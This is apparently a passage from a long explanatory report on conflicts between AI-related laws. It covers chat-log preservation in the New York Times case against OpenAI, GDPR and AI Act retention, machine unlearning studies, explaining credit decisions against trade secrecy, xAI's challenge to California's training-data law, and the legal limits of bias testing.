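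Removing identifying details could in principle resolve the conflict with data protection law altogether, because the GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data. But chat logs are hard to anonymise. Someone who describes their job, town and divorce may be recognisable without a name, and a tool that removes every such clue also removes evidence. In December 2025, OpenAI produced a first version of the sample with over 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool. According to the News Plaintiffs, Wang put this at more than a thousand per conversation and called the result "unusable". OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions in January. The parties could thus adjust the balance between privacy and evidence by changing how much was redacted, which they could not do with an order to keep everything.

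In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before the company installed a filter against reproducing protected books and articles. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) adds that she put off deciding an earlier request for sanctions.

### The request for sanctions

The publishers filed a much broader request on 9 July 2026. The News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI went on deleting chats after the order of 13 May 2025, so that it had to replace more than a million of the 20 million conversations in the sample. They also accuse it of deleting billions of chats since the Times sued, and of hiding that it could already search its logs for their articles. They want the court to:

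- bar OpenAI from relying on the sample;
- find that the logs contain, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" copying;
- stop OpenAI from arguing otherwise;
- tell the jury that these findings are binding;
- make OpenAI pay their costs.

OpenAI answered in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and to avoid having to prove their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026). The company said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars producing evidence.

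Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can act against a party that loses electronic evidence because it did not take reasonable steps to preserve it. The court can impose the harshest measures, such as telling jurors to assume that the lost evidence was unfavourable, only if the party intended to deprive the other side of it. A company that erased a chat because the GDPR required it can plausibly deny that intent. This defence is weaker once a court has ordered the company to keep the data, because Rule 37(b) allows sanctions for disobeying an order even without that intent.

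OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, a company timeline with entries up to 30 October 2026, lists no ruling on the request. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the main copyright question was also still open in early November, when the parties were waiting for a ruling on whether they needed a trial.

### When one legal system requires both

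The EU's own laws also tell companies to keep some AI data and delete other data. The AI Act sets these minimum periods for high-risk systems:

| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period | Personal data in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs (Article 19) | The provider, if it controls the logs | Six months | Often |
| Automatic logs (Article 26(6)) | The deployer, if it controls the logs | Six months | Often |
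| Technical documentation and related papers (Article 18) | The provider | Ten years after the system goes on the market | Little, mainly names of staff |

The GDPR's storage limitation principle allows a company to keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as its purpose for processing the data requires, and sets no fixed maximum period. The right to erasure can require deletion sooner.

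The ten-year rule causes the least trouble because it covers a description of the training data, including where the data came from and how the provider selected it, but not the data itself. A provider can delete the CVs it used to train a hiring tool and keep the description. It may hesitate to do so because the Act lets authorities ask for access to training data, but the Act does not specify how long the provider must keep the data available.

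Personal data is harder to keep out of the logs. Article 12 requires logs so that people can trace malfunctions and monitor how the system works. For most systems, the Act doesn't list what a log must contain. It does for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs must include the input data that led to a match and identify the people who checked the result, so they necessarily contain personal data.

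Unlike in the American case, the GDPR's exception for legal obligations applies here, because the AI Act is EU law. Articles 19 and 26(6) of the Act require companies to keep logs for six months unless other law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. The GDPR does not provide otherwise for data that a company must keep under EU law, because it lifts the right to erasure for that data. The duty to keep the log therefore overrides the right to erasure for six months, but only for data that is necessary for the log.

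For example, an employer might use a high-risk hiring tool that rejects an applicant on 1 March. The log records the time, the software version, an application number, the score and the whole CV, which the developer included for convenience. On 1 May the applicant asks the employer to erase everything.

1. The employer must keep the time, version, number and score until at least 1 September, because without them nobody could reconstruct the decision. The exception covers these.
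2. The copy of the CV is probably unnecessary for the log. The exception doesn't cover it, so the employer should delete it unless it has another reason to keep it.
3. After 1 September the employer needs a new justification. A discrimination claim that it reasonably expects would do, under the exception for legal claims. The general thought that old logs might be useful one day would not.

The third step is not clear-cut, because six months is only a minimum. The Act requires a retention period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, which is a matter of judgment, so a company might argue that its legal obligation lasts for a year or more.

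Fazlioglu writes that logs can also complicate the rights to rectification and objection. Correcting an entry could spoil a log that an auditor needs in its original state, much as cutting out a customer's data did in the bank example. The GDPR partly solves this by allowing people to complete their data with a supplementary statement, so the employer can attach a correction and leave the original entry unchanged. The right to object does not apply when a company processes data because EU law requires it to.

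For most systems, the duties to keep and to delete data are in tension but do not strictly conflict. They strictly conflict only when logs are badly designed, for example when the employer's supplier has built a system that cannot delete a CV without destroying the rest of the log entry.

### Can a trained model forget a person?

Deleting a stored chat or CV does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. No single weight holds a given person's data, but models sometimes repeat a passage from their training data word for word, which researchers call memorisation.

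In Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024, the EDPB concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract the personal data of people in the training set, or that a user could obtain such data through queries, even by accident. The developer has to consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. If the model meets this test, the GDPR does not apply to the model itself and so does not require anything in it to be erased.

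Five months earlier, Hamburg's data protection authority had argued that a language model's weights contain no personal data, so people can demand changes to the outputs but not to the model. The EDPB's test is harder to apply but fits the evidence on memorisation better.

The EDPB said authorities can order a developer that trained a model unlawfully to erase the data concerned or the whole training set. It said they can also order the developer to erase the model if nothing milder works and the measure is proportionate. The US Federal Trade Commission used this last remedy in 2021, when it required the photo app company Everalbum to delete models it had developed with users' photos. The New York Times, which wants OpenAI to keep its chat records, also asked in its complaint that models incorporating the newspaper's articles be destroyed.

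In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that coded data can be personal data for the organisation that holds the key but not for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify anyone. By analogy, a model could contain personal data for its developer but not for every company that uses it.

Two months later, courts in London and Munich ruled a week apart on whether AI models contain copies of the works they were trained on. The English High Court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty Images' photographs, because its weights do not store them. The Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics, because the models reproduced them in response to simple prompts. Neither copyright case concerned the GDPR, but the Munich court's reasoning is close to the EDPB's, since both treat data that can be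 extracted from a model as present in it.

The surest way to erase someone's data from a model is to retrain it without that data, which can cost many millions of dollars for a large model. Developers would like to use machine unlearning instead, which changes an existing model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. In tests published in 2024 and 2025, most of the information often remained after unlearning.

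In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang and colleagues examined methods designed to remove knowledge from a model without damaging its other abilities. On average, the models retained 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. That figure rose to 83% when the researchers rounded the models' weights to four bits each, a routine way to make a model cheaper to run. The methods had apparently changed the weights so little that rounding undid much of the change.

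Deeb and Roger (2024) used a different check in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They took models from which a set of facts had supposedly been removed, retrained them on some of those facts, and tested them on the rest. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining, so the information must still have been in the weights.

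A 2025 competition, SemEval-2025 Task 4, came closer to an actual erasure request. Its organisers trained models on documents that included invented biographies with phone numbers and home addresses, and 26 teams tried to make the models forget some of the documents. The second-placed team scored 0.944 out of 1 for forgetting the right documents and retaining the others, but only 0.048 for preventing an attacker from telling the forgotten documents apart from ones the model had never seen. Its model no longer reproduced the data, but still responded to those documents in an unusual way that showed it had been trained on them. The winning team scored 0.847 on the second measure and 0.827 on the first.

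These experiments used fairly small models, and unlearning methods may have improved since, but the results still bear directly on the EDPB's test. Ordinary users compress models, so compression surely counts as a means that someone is reasonably likely to use. Retraining requires access to the weights, and a company that offers its model only through its own website can deny outsiders that access. Such a company can also add a filter that blocks answers about a particular person. The filter leaves the weights unchanged, but it may make extraction unlikely enough to satisfy the EDPB.

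Neither option works for a developer that has published its model's weights. Anyone can remove the filter or retrain the model, and even a perfect unlearning method would not remove the data from copies that other people have already downloaded.

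## Must a company explain an AI decision if that reveals a trade secret?

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had rated her a bad risk. When the customer, known in court as CK, pressed for an explanation, the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria said that trade secrecy excused it from telling her any more. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, ruled on the dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

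The agency's earlier explanation to CK made little sense. It said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight, and it sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. An Austrian federal court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, then decided that the agency had complied, although it had given CK no further information. CK challenged the city's decision in Vienna's administrative court, which asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

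Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that CK should get the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she scored on each factor, and the ranges within which different data earn the same value. In the expert's view, the agency would also have to list the scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

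The Court of Justice instead read the right as requiring the agency to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's data, clearly enough for her to contest the result. The system's complexity does not excuse the agency from this duty. Sending her only a formula, or a description of every step of the calculation, would not count as an explanation, because she could not understand it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

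This reading removes much of the conflict, because the formula is what a competitor would most want but is of little use to a customer who was refused.

### Who decides what stays secret?

Sometimes even a plain explanation reveals something valuable. Under Austrian law, people generally had no right of access if it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules this out, because EU law requires case-by-case balancing and a member state cannot fix the result in advance.

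EU legislation alone doesn't settle the question. The GDPR's preamble says that people's access to their data should not harm trade secrets, but that this must not lead a company to withhold all information. The preamble to the 2016 Trade Secrets Directive says that the directive should not affect people's right of access to their data. Each law defers to the other, much as the AI Act and the GDPR do over logs.

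Under the Court's ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

Dun & Bradstreet could have told CK everything without breaking trade-secret law, so its duty to explain was in tension with that law but did not strictly conflict with it. The directive defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known, has commercial value for that reason, and has a holder who takes reasonable steps to protect it. The law lets the holder stop others from taking the secret but doesn't punish a holder who reveals it. A bank that licenses its scoring model from a developer has less freedom to disclose, because it may have promised in the contract not to reveal how the model works. But a private contract doesn't normally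 cancel a statutory duty, and confidentiality agreements often make an exception for disclosures that the law requires.

The ruling does not settle whether a company must contact the authority every time it withholds something or only once the person complains. The difference matters because a large lender might refuse thousands of people a month. The ruling also leaves open how much weight a trade secret deserves. The Vienna court had asked what rights CK would have over evidence that only the judge could see, and the Court listed none in its answer. CK may therefore lack even the protection that the directive gives parties in lawsuits over stolen trade secrets, where judges can restrict access to documents but must let at least one person from each side see them.

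The GDPR right also depends on the decision being fully automated. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the Court interpreted this condition broadly, holding that a credit score is an automated decision if a lender or other third party relies heavily on it. Article 86 of the AI Act applies even if a human made the final choice. It gives people affected by a decision based on most kinds of high-risk system a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

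Under Article 86, the deployer owes the explanation, but the provider usually holds the secrets. An employer that has never seen the inner workings of a hiring tool cannot reveal them, so it has to rely on the provider's instructions. These must enable users to interpret the system's outputs, as Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025) note in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*. This protects the provider's secret well, but if the instructions are poor, the applicant's explanation will be too.

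### Explaining a decision without handing over the model

The Court's suggestion matches what computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation. Prajescu and Confalonieri define it as the minimal change in the input that would have led to a different outcome.

Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores at least 400 on this formula:

score = 300 + 4 × (income in thousands of euros) − 60 × (missed payments) + 10 × (years at current address)

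An applicant earns €30,000, has missed one payment and has lived at the same address for two years. The score is 300 + 120 − 60 + 20 = 380, so the lender refuses. It can explain the refusal without mentioning the formula, by saying that the missed payment counted most against the applicant and describing what would have changed the result:

| If the applicant had... | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
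| no missed payment | 440 | approved |
| an income of €35,000 | 400 | approved |
| four years at the same address | 400 | approved |

This is a useful explanation. If the missed payment is a clerical error, the applicant now knows what to dispute.

It also tells a rival lender something. The last two rows show that two more years at an address are worth as much as €5,000 of extra income. More explanations would reveal more. Suppose the lender tells every refused applicant the lowest income at which it would have said yes:

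- someone with no missed payments who has just moved needs €25,000;
- someone with one missed payment who has just moved needs €40,000;
- someone with no missed payments and two years at the same address needs €20,000.

A rival that guesses the score is a simple weighted sum can now work out the whole rule. The required income starts at €25,000, rises by €15,000 for each missed payment and falls by €2,500 for each year at the address. For the first applicant this gives 25,000 + 15,000 − 5,000 = €35,000, which matches the table. The rival can predict every decision, even though it still doesn't know the points or the pass mark.

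A rival needs only *n* well-chosen answers of this kind to copy a model that is a weighted sum of *n* factors. Most modern models are more complex and would take far more answers to copy, but a public website that answered unlimited "what if" questions could supply them. The GDPR right is much less risky because people can only ask about decisions on themselves, so a rival would have to recruit refused applicants. A lender can lower the risk further by rounding its figures or by naming a factor without a threshold, though "a higher income would have helped" is much less useful to an applicant than "€35,000 would have been enough".

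Another weakness of counterfactuals is that the applicant has to take them on trust. CK received an explanation that did not fit the decision, and she could not have found out why without seeing more than the agency wanted to disclose. Someone with access to the real calculation has to check the explanation, which is a good reason to send the disputed material to an authority or court even when the applicant will never see it.

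### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled applicants who are refused credit to a statement of specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, lenders must give the principal reasons, and telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

The official commentary on Regulation B requires less than the Court of Justice. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender scored, but the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Such a notice carries little risk for the lender in the example above, because it reveals no weights or thresholds. The applicant learns which part of the file to check, but not that two more years at the same address would have been enough.

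For a while, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, had guidance on how these duties applied to AI. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered credit decisions based on complex algorithms. According to NASCUS, an association of state credit union supervisors, it made clear that the duty to give reasons applied equally to "black box" models. Law firm commentary on JD Supra added that lenders who use another company's model are not excused either. The later *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) dealt with AI and the CFPB's sample forms, which list common reasons for a refusal.

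The CFPB has withdrawn both circulars. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists the first as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the second among the 67 documents. The Act and Regulation B, which the circulars interpreted, still require specific reasons and contain no exception for models that the lender cannot understand. But lenders no longer have current guidance from the regulator on how these laws apply to AI, and a future CFPB could interpret them differently.

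### Publishing what a model was trained on

Laws on training data require disclosure to everybody, so a secret revealed in this way is gone for good.

Under Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training. The Act's preamble says that the summary should take trade secrets into account and be comprehensive in scope instead of technically detailed. In the template the European Commission issued in July 2025, providers give the size of their data in broad bands and name the large public datasets they used. For data collected from websites, they list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content, and smaller companies list fewer.

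California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 to generative AI systems that the public can use, including systems released as far back as 2022. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the twelve topics the summary must cover. They include the sources or owners of the data, the number of data points (which can be given as a range), whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned it. No template shows how much detail is enough.

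xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued the state in December 2025 and asked the court to suspend the law while the case went on. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company claims trade secrets in the sources of its data, the size of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them. Its example is legal data. Most developers might use the websites of the courts, so one that also finds less obvious sources can train a better model, and rivals who learned of those sources would immediately go and get them too.

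xAI argues that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids for property. The Supreme Court accepted in 1984 that a trade secret can be property protected by that amendment. xAI's other main argument is that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises a brief opposing this argument. The institute, which works on free speech, replies that accurate information about products helps people make informed decisions, so courts should review laws requiring it less strictly. xAI also calls AB 2013 unconstitutionally vague.

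Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, saw a strength and a weakness in xAI's property claim. The law covers models that companies built before they knew they would have to disclose anything, which helps xAI. But OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted general summaries without apparent difficulty. If California accepts those, xAI will have to show why its own summary would reveal more.

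Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to suspend California's AI training data law on 4 March 2026. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he found xAI's claims too abstract. The company had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals".

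A company that claims a trade secret has to describe it to prove that it exists, but it need not do so in public. US courts can restrict who sees such evidence, and xAI points out in its own motion that they have issued protective orders for AI training data in other cases.

The outcome of the free speech claim depends on how strictly a court examines the law. Under strict scrutiny, which xAI wants, California would need a compelling reason and a law closely fitted to it. The most lenient test applies to purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures. Bernal chose an intermediate test because the summaries inform people who are choosing a product. That test requires the state to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. The Volokh Conspiracy quotes his conclusion that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown that it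 was likely to. He left open the possibility that evidence later in the case might show the summaries to be of little use to consumers.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November 2026. It had not ruled by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, and the law remains in effect. xAI told the court that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals. California answered that the company still hadn't identified a specific secret that it would have to publish. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information ends. Other legislatures have reason to care about the answer. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that nearly any disclosure law could be at risk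 if the court applies strict scrutiny and AB 2013 fails.

The disclosures posted so far suggest that the conflict depends on the level of detail. According to Popular AI, OpenAI groups its data into broad categories such as public material, data from partners, users and human trainers, and synthetic data. xAI's summary, posted the day after it sued, is similarly broad. Neither document has enough detail for a competitor to build a model, or for an illustrator to find out whether Grok trained on a particular drawing. If California insists on named sources, the summaries will become more useful, but xAI's objection will also become more serious.

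The EU has reduced this uncertainty with a template that specifies the level of detail required. The template may also affect the American argument, because a company that publishes its main web sources in Europe can't reasonably claim that the same list is a secret in California.

### Who should see the secret?

Much of the conflict between explaining a decision and protecting a trade secret depends on who receives the information. A company might reasonably refuse to publish its formula but have no good reason to hide it from a judge.

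| Recipient | What they typically get | What they can check | Risk to the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | A summary of the training data | General claims about the model | High if the summary is detailed, since nobody can take it back |
| The affected person | The main factors, or a counterfactual | Their own data and the reasons given | Low for one answer, higher for many |
| A regulator | Documents, data and sometimes source code | Whether the system complies with the law | Low, if staff keep it confidential |
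| A judge in private | Whatever is in dispute | Whether the secret is real and the explanation true | Low, but the other side may not see the evidence |

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the authorities that enforce it to protect trade secrets, including source code, to request only the data they strictly need, and to secure that data against intruders. The GDPR gives data protection authorities access to all the information they need for their work but binds their staff to professional secrecy, even after they leave.

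California's SB 53, a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish. Sokhansanj describes this as a "safety valve" that makes developers less likely to claim that the state has taken their property, though it may also make the documents less informative. AB 2013 has no such provision, which is one reason xAI could challenge it as a taking.

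Critics of trade secrecy object that it also hides mistakes. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), researchers who support California in the xAI appeal warn that undisclosed training data can conceal personal information, illegal material and "benchmark contamination", which occurs when a model is trained on the questions later used to test it. For individual decisions, Prajescu and Confalonieri cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used an opaque model to detect fraud. The model was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality, and the authorities ordered families to repay money they had not obtained by fraud. The tax authority was a public body, not a company protecting trade secrets, but the families were no better able to see what had gone wrong.

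The companies reply that people should judge a model by its results. xAI says that consumers care how well a model performs, that it publishes tests of this, including one for political bias, and that only competitors have the expertise to exploit details about datasets. It adds that companies will invest less in finding good data if they have to share what they find. Bernal was not persuaded that consumers could learn nothing useful from the summaries. Benchmark contamination also makes test results misleading, though a list of broad data categories would rarely reveal it. An auditor with access to the data could detect it, so the researchers' objection supports confidential inspection at least as strongly as it supports publication.

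For decisions about individuals, the companies' reply is much weaker. A credit model can be right about 99 applicants in 100 and wrong about CK, and she could not learn this from any published test. She needs an explanation of her own case and someone who can check it against the real calculation. Courts and regulators do not always have the expertise to do this. The Vienna court had to appoint an expert just to work out what the agency should disclose, and the Court of Justice answered its questions more than five years after the first judgment in CK's favour.

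## Can bias in an AI system be measured and corrected without breaking another law?

An explanation like the one CK wanted can expose a mistake about one person, but it rarely shows that a system treats a whole group worse. Detecting that requires comparing many people's outcomes by group, and European law restricts the use of information about who belongs to which group. Correcting a bias can also create a legal problem, because a change that helps one group may count as discrimination against another.

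Leaving ethnicity out of an AI system doesn't ensure that the system is unbiased. Van Bekkum gives an example modelled on a real Dutch audit. A government agency pays smaller grants to students who live with their parents, and uses AI to find students who lie about where they live. The system uses type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. Each of these could be a proxy for ethnicity, meaning a factor so closely correlated with ethnicity that using it has much the same effect. The agency can check this only if it has some information about the students' ethnicity.

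### When does the GDPR restrict bias testing?

EU equality directives protect six characteristics: age, gender, disability, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation. Van Bekkum points out that the last four are also special-category data, which Article 9 of the GDPR bans companies from processing unless an exception applies. The conflict therefore arises only for those four, and a company can test for age and gender bias under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

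One exception is explicit consent, but people must be free to refuse. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) explains that job applicants may fear that refusing will count against them, so employers generally can't rely on their consent. That left many companies with a duty not to discriminate and no lawful way to check directly whether they were discriminating.

### The six conditions of Article 4a

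The AI Act's exception for bias testing, now in Article 4a, is meant to solve this problem. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept the six conditions of the old Article 10(5):

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
2. The company limits re-use of the data by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security, including replacing names with codes.
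3. Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data, and the company documents their access.
4. No other party receives the data or has access to it.
5. The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
6. The company's records explain why it strictly needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

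Each condition is reasonable, but several are awkward in practice. A compliance checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) suggests proving strict necessity with a statistical analysis showing that the company could not reliably detect the bias without the sensitive data. But it is hard to show that a substitute gives the wrong answer without using the sensitive data to find the right one. A company could get round this by starting with a small sample of that data. Van Bekkum thinks that a sample will often be enough for the whole test, and that strict necessity also requires the provider to state precisely which biases it is looking for.

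The ban on access by other parties makes outside checks harder. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) notes that New York City requires independent bias audits of AI that employers use in employment decisions. A company that collected ethnicity data under Article 4a could not simply send that data to such an auditor. It would probably have to run the auditor's tests itself and hand over only the totals, so the auditor would have to trust the company's data.

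The deletion rule sets a maximum retention period, like the one that caused trouble for the Illinois employer. A provider that corrects its model in March and updates it in September will need to test it again, but may no longer have the data to do so. A rejected applicant who sues might also want the data as evidence. Article 4a has no exception for lawsuits, though the company could argue that the GDPR's separate derogation for legal claims lets it keep a copy. It can't keep the data just in case it proves useful for something else. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* concludes that a recruiter that collects sensitive data to correct a bias and then uses it for other purposes would break both the AI Act and the GDPR.

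The Omnibus also opened the exception to deployers and to AI that is not high-risk. The preamble gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences, where bias can prevent certain groups from getting public services. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the campaign group EDRi, lists special-category data among the areas where the Omnibus "weakens or complicates safeguards".

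Article 4a already applies, but the duty it is meant to support, examining data for bias, binds providers of high-risk systems only from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The preamble says the early start lets providers prepare. But until the duty begins, they, like everyone else, can't cite it as their legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR.

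It is also unclear whether Article 4a covers systems already in use, where a lot of bias shows up. He and colleagues read the draft Omnibus as limited to training, validation and testing data, although the AI Act also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after they go on the market. In the final text, the paragraph for providers of high-risk systems still refers to the duties on those data sets, but the paragraph for everyone else does not. Read literally, the text would let an employer, but not the company that built its hiring tool, use ethnicity data to check the tool's live decisions. Lawmakers probably did not intend this, and the guidelines expected from the Commission and the EDPB could settle the question.

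### How far off is a guess?

A company that doesn't have the data can try to infer it. In the United States, Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking applicants about race except for home loans, so lenders that test for bias often guess it from surnames and addresses.

Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants from group A and 50% from group B. The groups are the same size, and the lender correctly guesses the group of 80% of the applicants in each.

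- Of every 100 people it labels A, 80 are really A and 20 are B. It approves 48 of the former and 10 of the latter, or 58 in all.
- Of every 100 people it labels B, 80 are really B and 20 are A. It approves 40 of the former and 12 of the latter, or 52 in all.

The lender measures a gap of 6 points when the true gap is 10. In general, if the groups are the same size and the guess is right with probability *q* for both, the measured gap is (2*q* − 1) times the true one.

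An error of this size can change the result of an audit. Under the "80% rule", a rule of thumb in American employment law, a group's selection rate suggests discrimination if it is below 80% of the most successful group's rate. If the true rates are 60% and 45%, the ratio is 75%, which fails. With the same guesses, the measured rates are 57% and 48%, a ratio of 84%, which passes.

A lender that knows *q* could correct the estimate by dividing the measured gap by 0.6, but this works only if the wrong guesses are unrelated to who gets approved. Suppose the lender decides by neighbourhood, approving 60% of applicants from the north of a city and 50% from the south. Each area has the same number of applicants. Four fifths of those in the north are A, and four fifths of those in the south are B. If the lender also guesses people's group from their neighbourhood, it is again right 80% of the time,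 but it measures a gap of 10 points when the true gap is 6. Dividing by 0.6 would make the error larger. Guesses of the same accuracy can therefore understate or exaggerate a bias, and the lender can't tell which without some real data.

Guessing people's sensitive traits doesn't avoid the GDPR either. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that information which reveals a sensitive trait indirectly, such as a partner's name that discloses someone's sexual orientation, is also special-category data. Guessing from faces is riskier still, because the AI Act restricts it too. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces Article 5(1)(g) of the amended Act, which bans systems that categorise individuals by their biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation. The ban does not cover labelling a lawfully acquired set of images, so a developer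 can probably label its test photos by apparent race, but should not build a tool that labels individual applicants this way.

### Synthetic data and public statistics

Synthetic data is artificial data that imitates the patterns in real data. Article 4a requires companies to prefer it to real data where it works, but van Bekkum notes that a provider needs a real sample to produce a representative imitation. The provider may therefore still need the exception to create the synthetic data, though it would need a smaller amount of sensitive data, and for less time.

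The information needed to measure a system's fairness often exists but is split between sources. For example, a bank knows whom it approved, and public statistics describe the population by group. *Beyond Internal Data* combines such sources to estimate the system's fairness, or to find the range that must contain the true figure.

Those limits can be wide. The lender that decides by neighbourhood, for example, might know only how many of the 100 applicants in each area it approved and how many belong to each group. Group A could then account for 40 to 60 of the 60 people approved in the north, and for 0 to 20 of the 50 approved in the south. Group A's approval rate could be as low as 40%, with group B's at 70%, or as high as 80%, with group B's at 30%. The lender could therefore be favouring B by as much as 30 percentage points or A by as much as 50. To narrow the range, it needs more data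 or an assumption, such as that people from the same neighbourhood have the same chance of approval whatever their group.

The public statistics also have to describe the people the system is used on. Van Bekkum explains that the agency in the Dutch student case could not use published figures on ethnicity by postcode because students who receive grants probably differ from the general population.

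### A third party that never sees the answers

The most promising substitute separates the people who need the result from the data that produces it. He and colleagues designed such a system for job platforms with a method called secure multi-party computation, which lets two organisations calculate something together without showing each other their data. It works in three steps:

1. After applicants learn the outcome, an independent body, such as a research centre, asks them for their ethnicity or other traits. Answering is voluntary.
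2. The independent body turns each answer into a number and splits it in two by adding a random number. If the answer is 3 and the random number is 58,214, the employer receives 58,217 and the independent body keeps −58,214. It then deletes the original answer. Neither number reveals anything without the other.
3. The two organisations' computers jointly work out totals, such as the share of each group that got an interview, without revealing any individual's answer to either side.

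The independent body also creates dummy numbers for people who decline, so the employer can't tell who answered. Applicants have less reason to feel pressured than if the employer had asked them, so their consent is more likely to be valid. Because consent is a separate exception, the company doesn't need to rely on Article 4a, and that article's ban on involving other parties doesn't apply.

The team tried the calculation on real data from InfoJobs, a Spanish job platform, and processed nearly 1.8 million applications in about 46 minutes. But InfoJobs only simulated the independent body, and the trial used age and gender, which are not special-category data and had already been volunteered by candidates. The trial therefore shows that the calculation is fast enough, but not that rejected candidates will disclose their religion to an independent body.

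Low participation would be a serious problem. If 100 people in each group answer and the true success rates are 60% and 50%, the 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Those who answer may also differ from those who don't. He and colleagues propose statistical corrections for this, but they rely on assumptions about the people who didn't answer. Their method also assumes that the two organisations don't collude, and no regulator has yet said who would qualify as a trusted third party.

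### Can an employer fix one kind of discrimination by committing another?

US employment law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their race, sex or another protected trait. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but harms one group more than others, without a good enough reason.

*DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026), a Courthouse News report, summarises the steps courts have used to test for disparate impact. Workers first have to show that a specific policy caused a significant statistical disparity. The employer can answer that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose. The workers can still win if they show that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

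An employer that discovers a disparity has a legal reason to remove it, but removing it because of race can be disparate treatment. The city of New Haven, Connecticut, faced this problem in 2003 after it held fire department promotion exams. On the exam for lieutenant, 58% of white candidates passed, but only 32% of Black and 20% of Hispanic candidates did. No Black candidate on either exam scored high enough to get one of the vacant posts. The city feared a disparate impact suit and threw out the results, so a group of mostly white firefighters who had done well sued it for disparate treatment.

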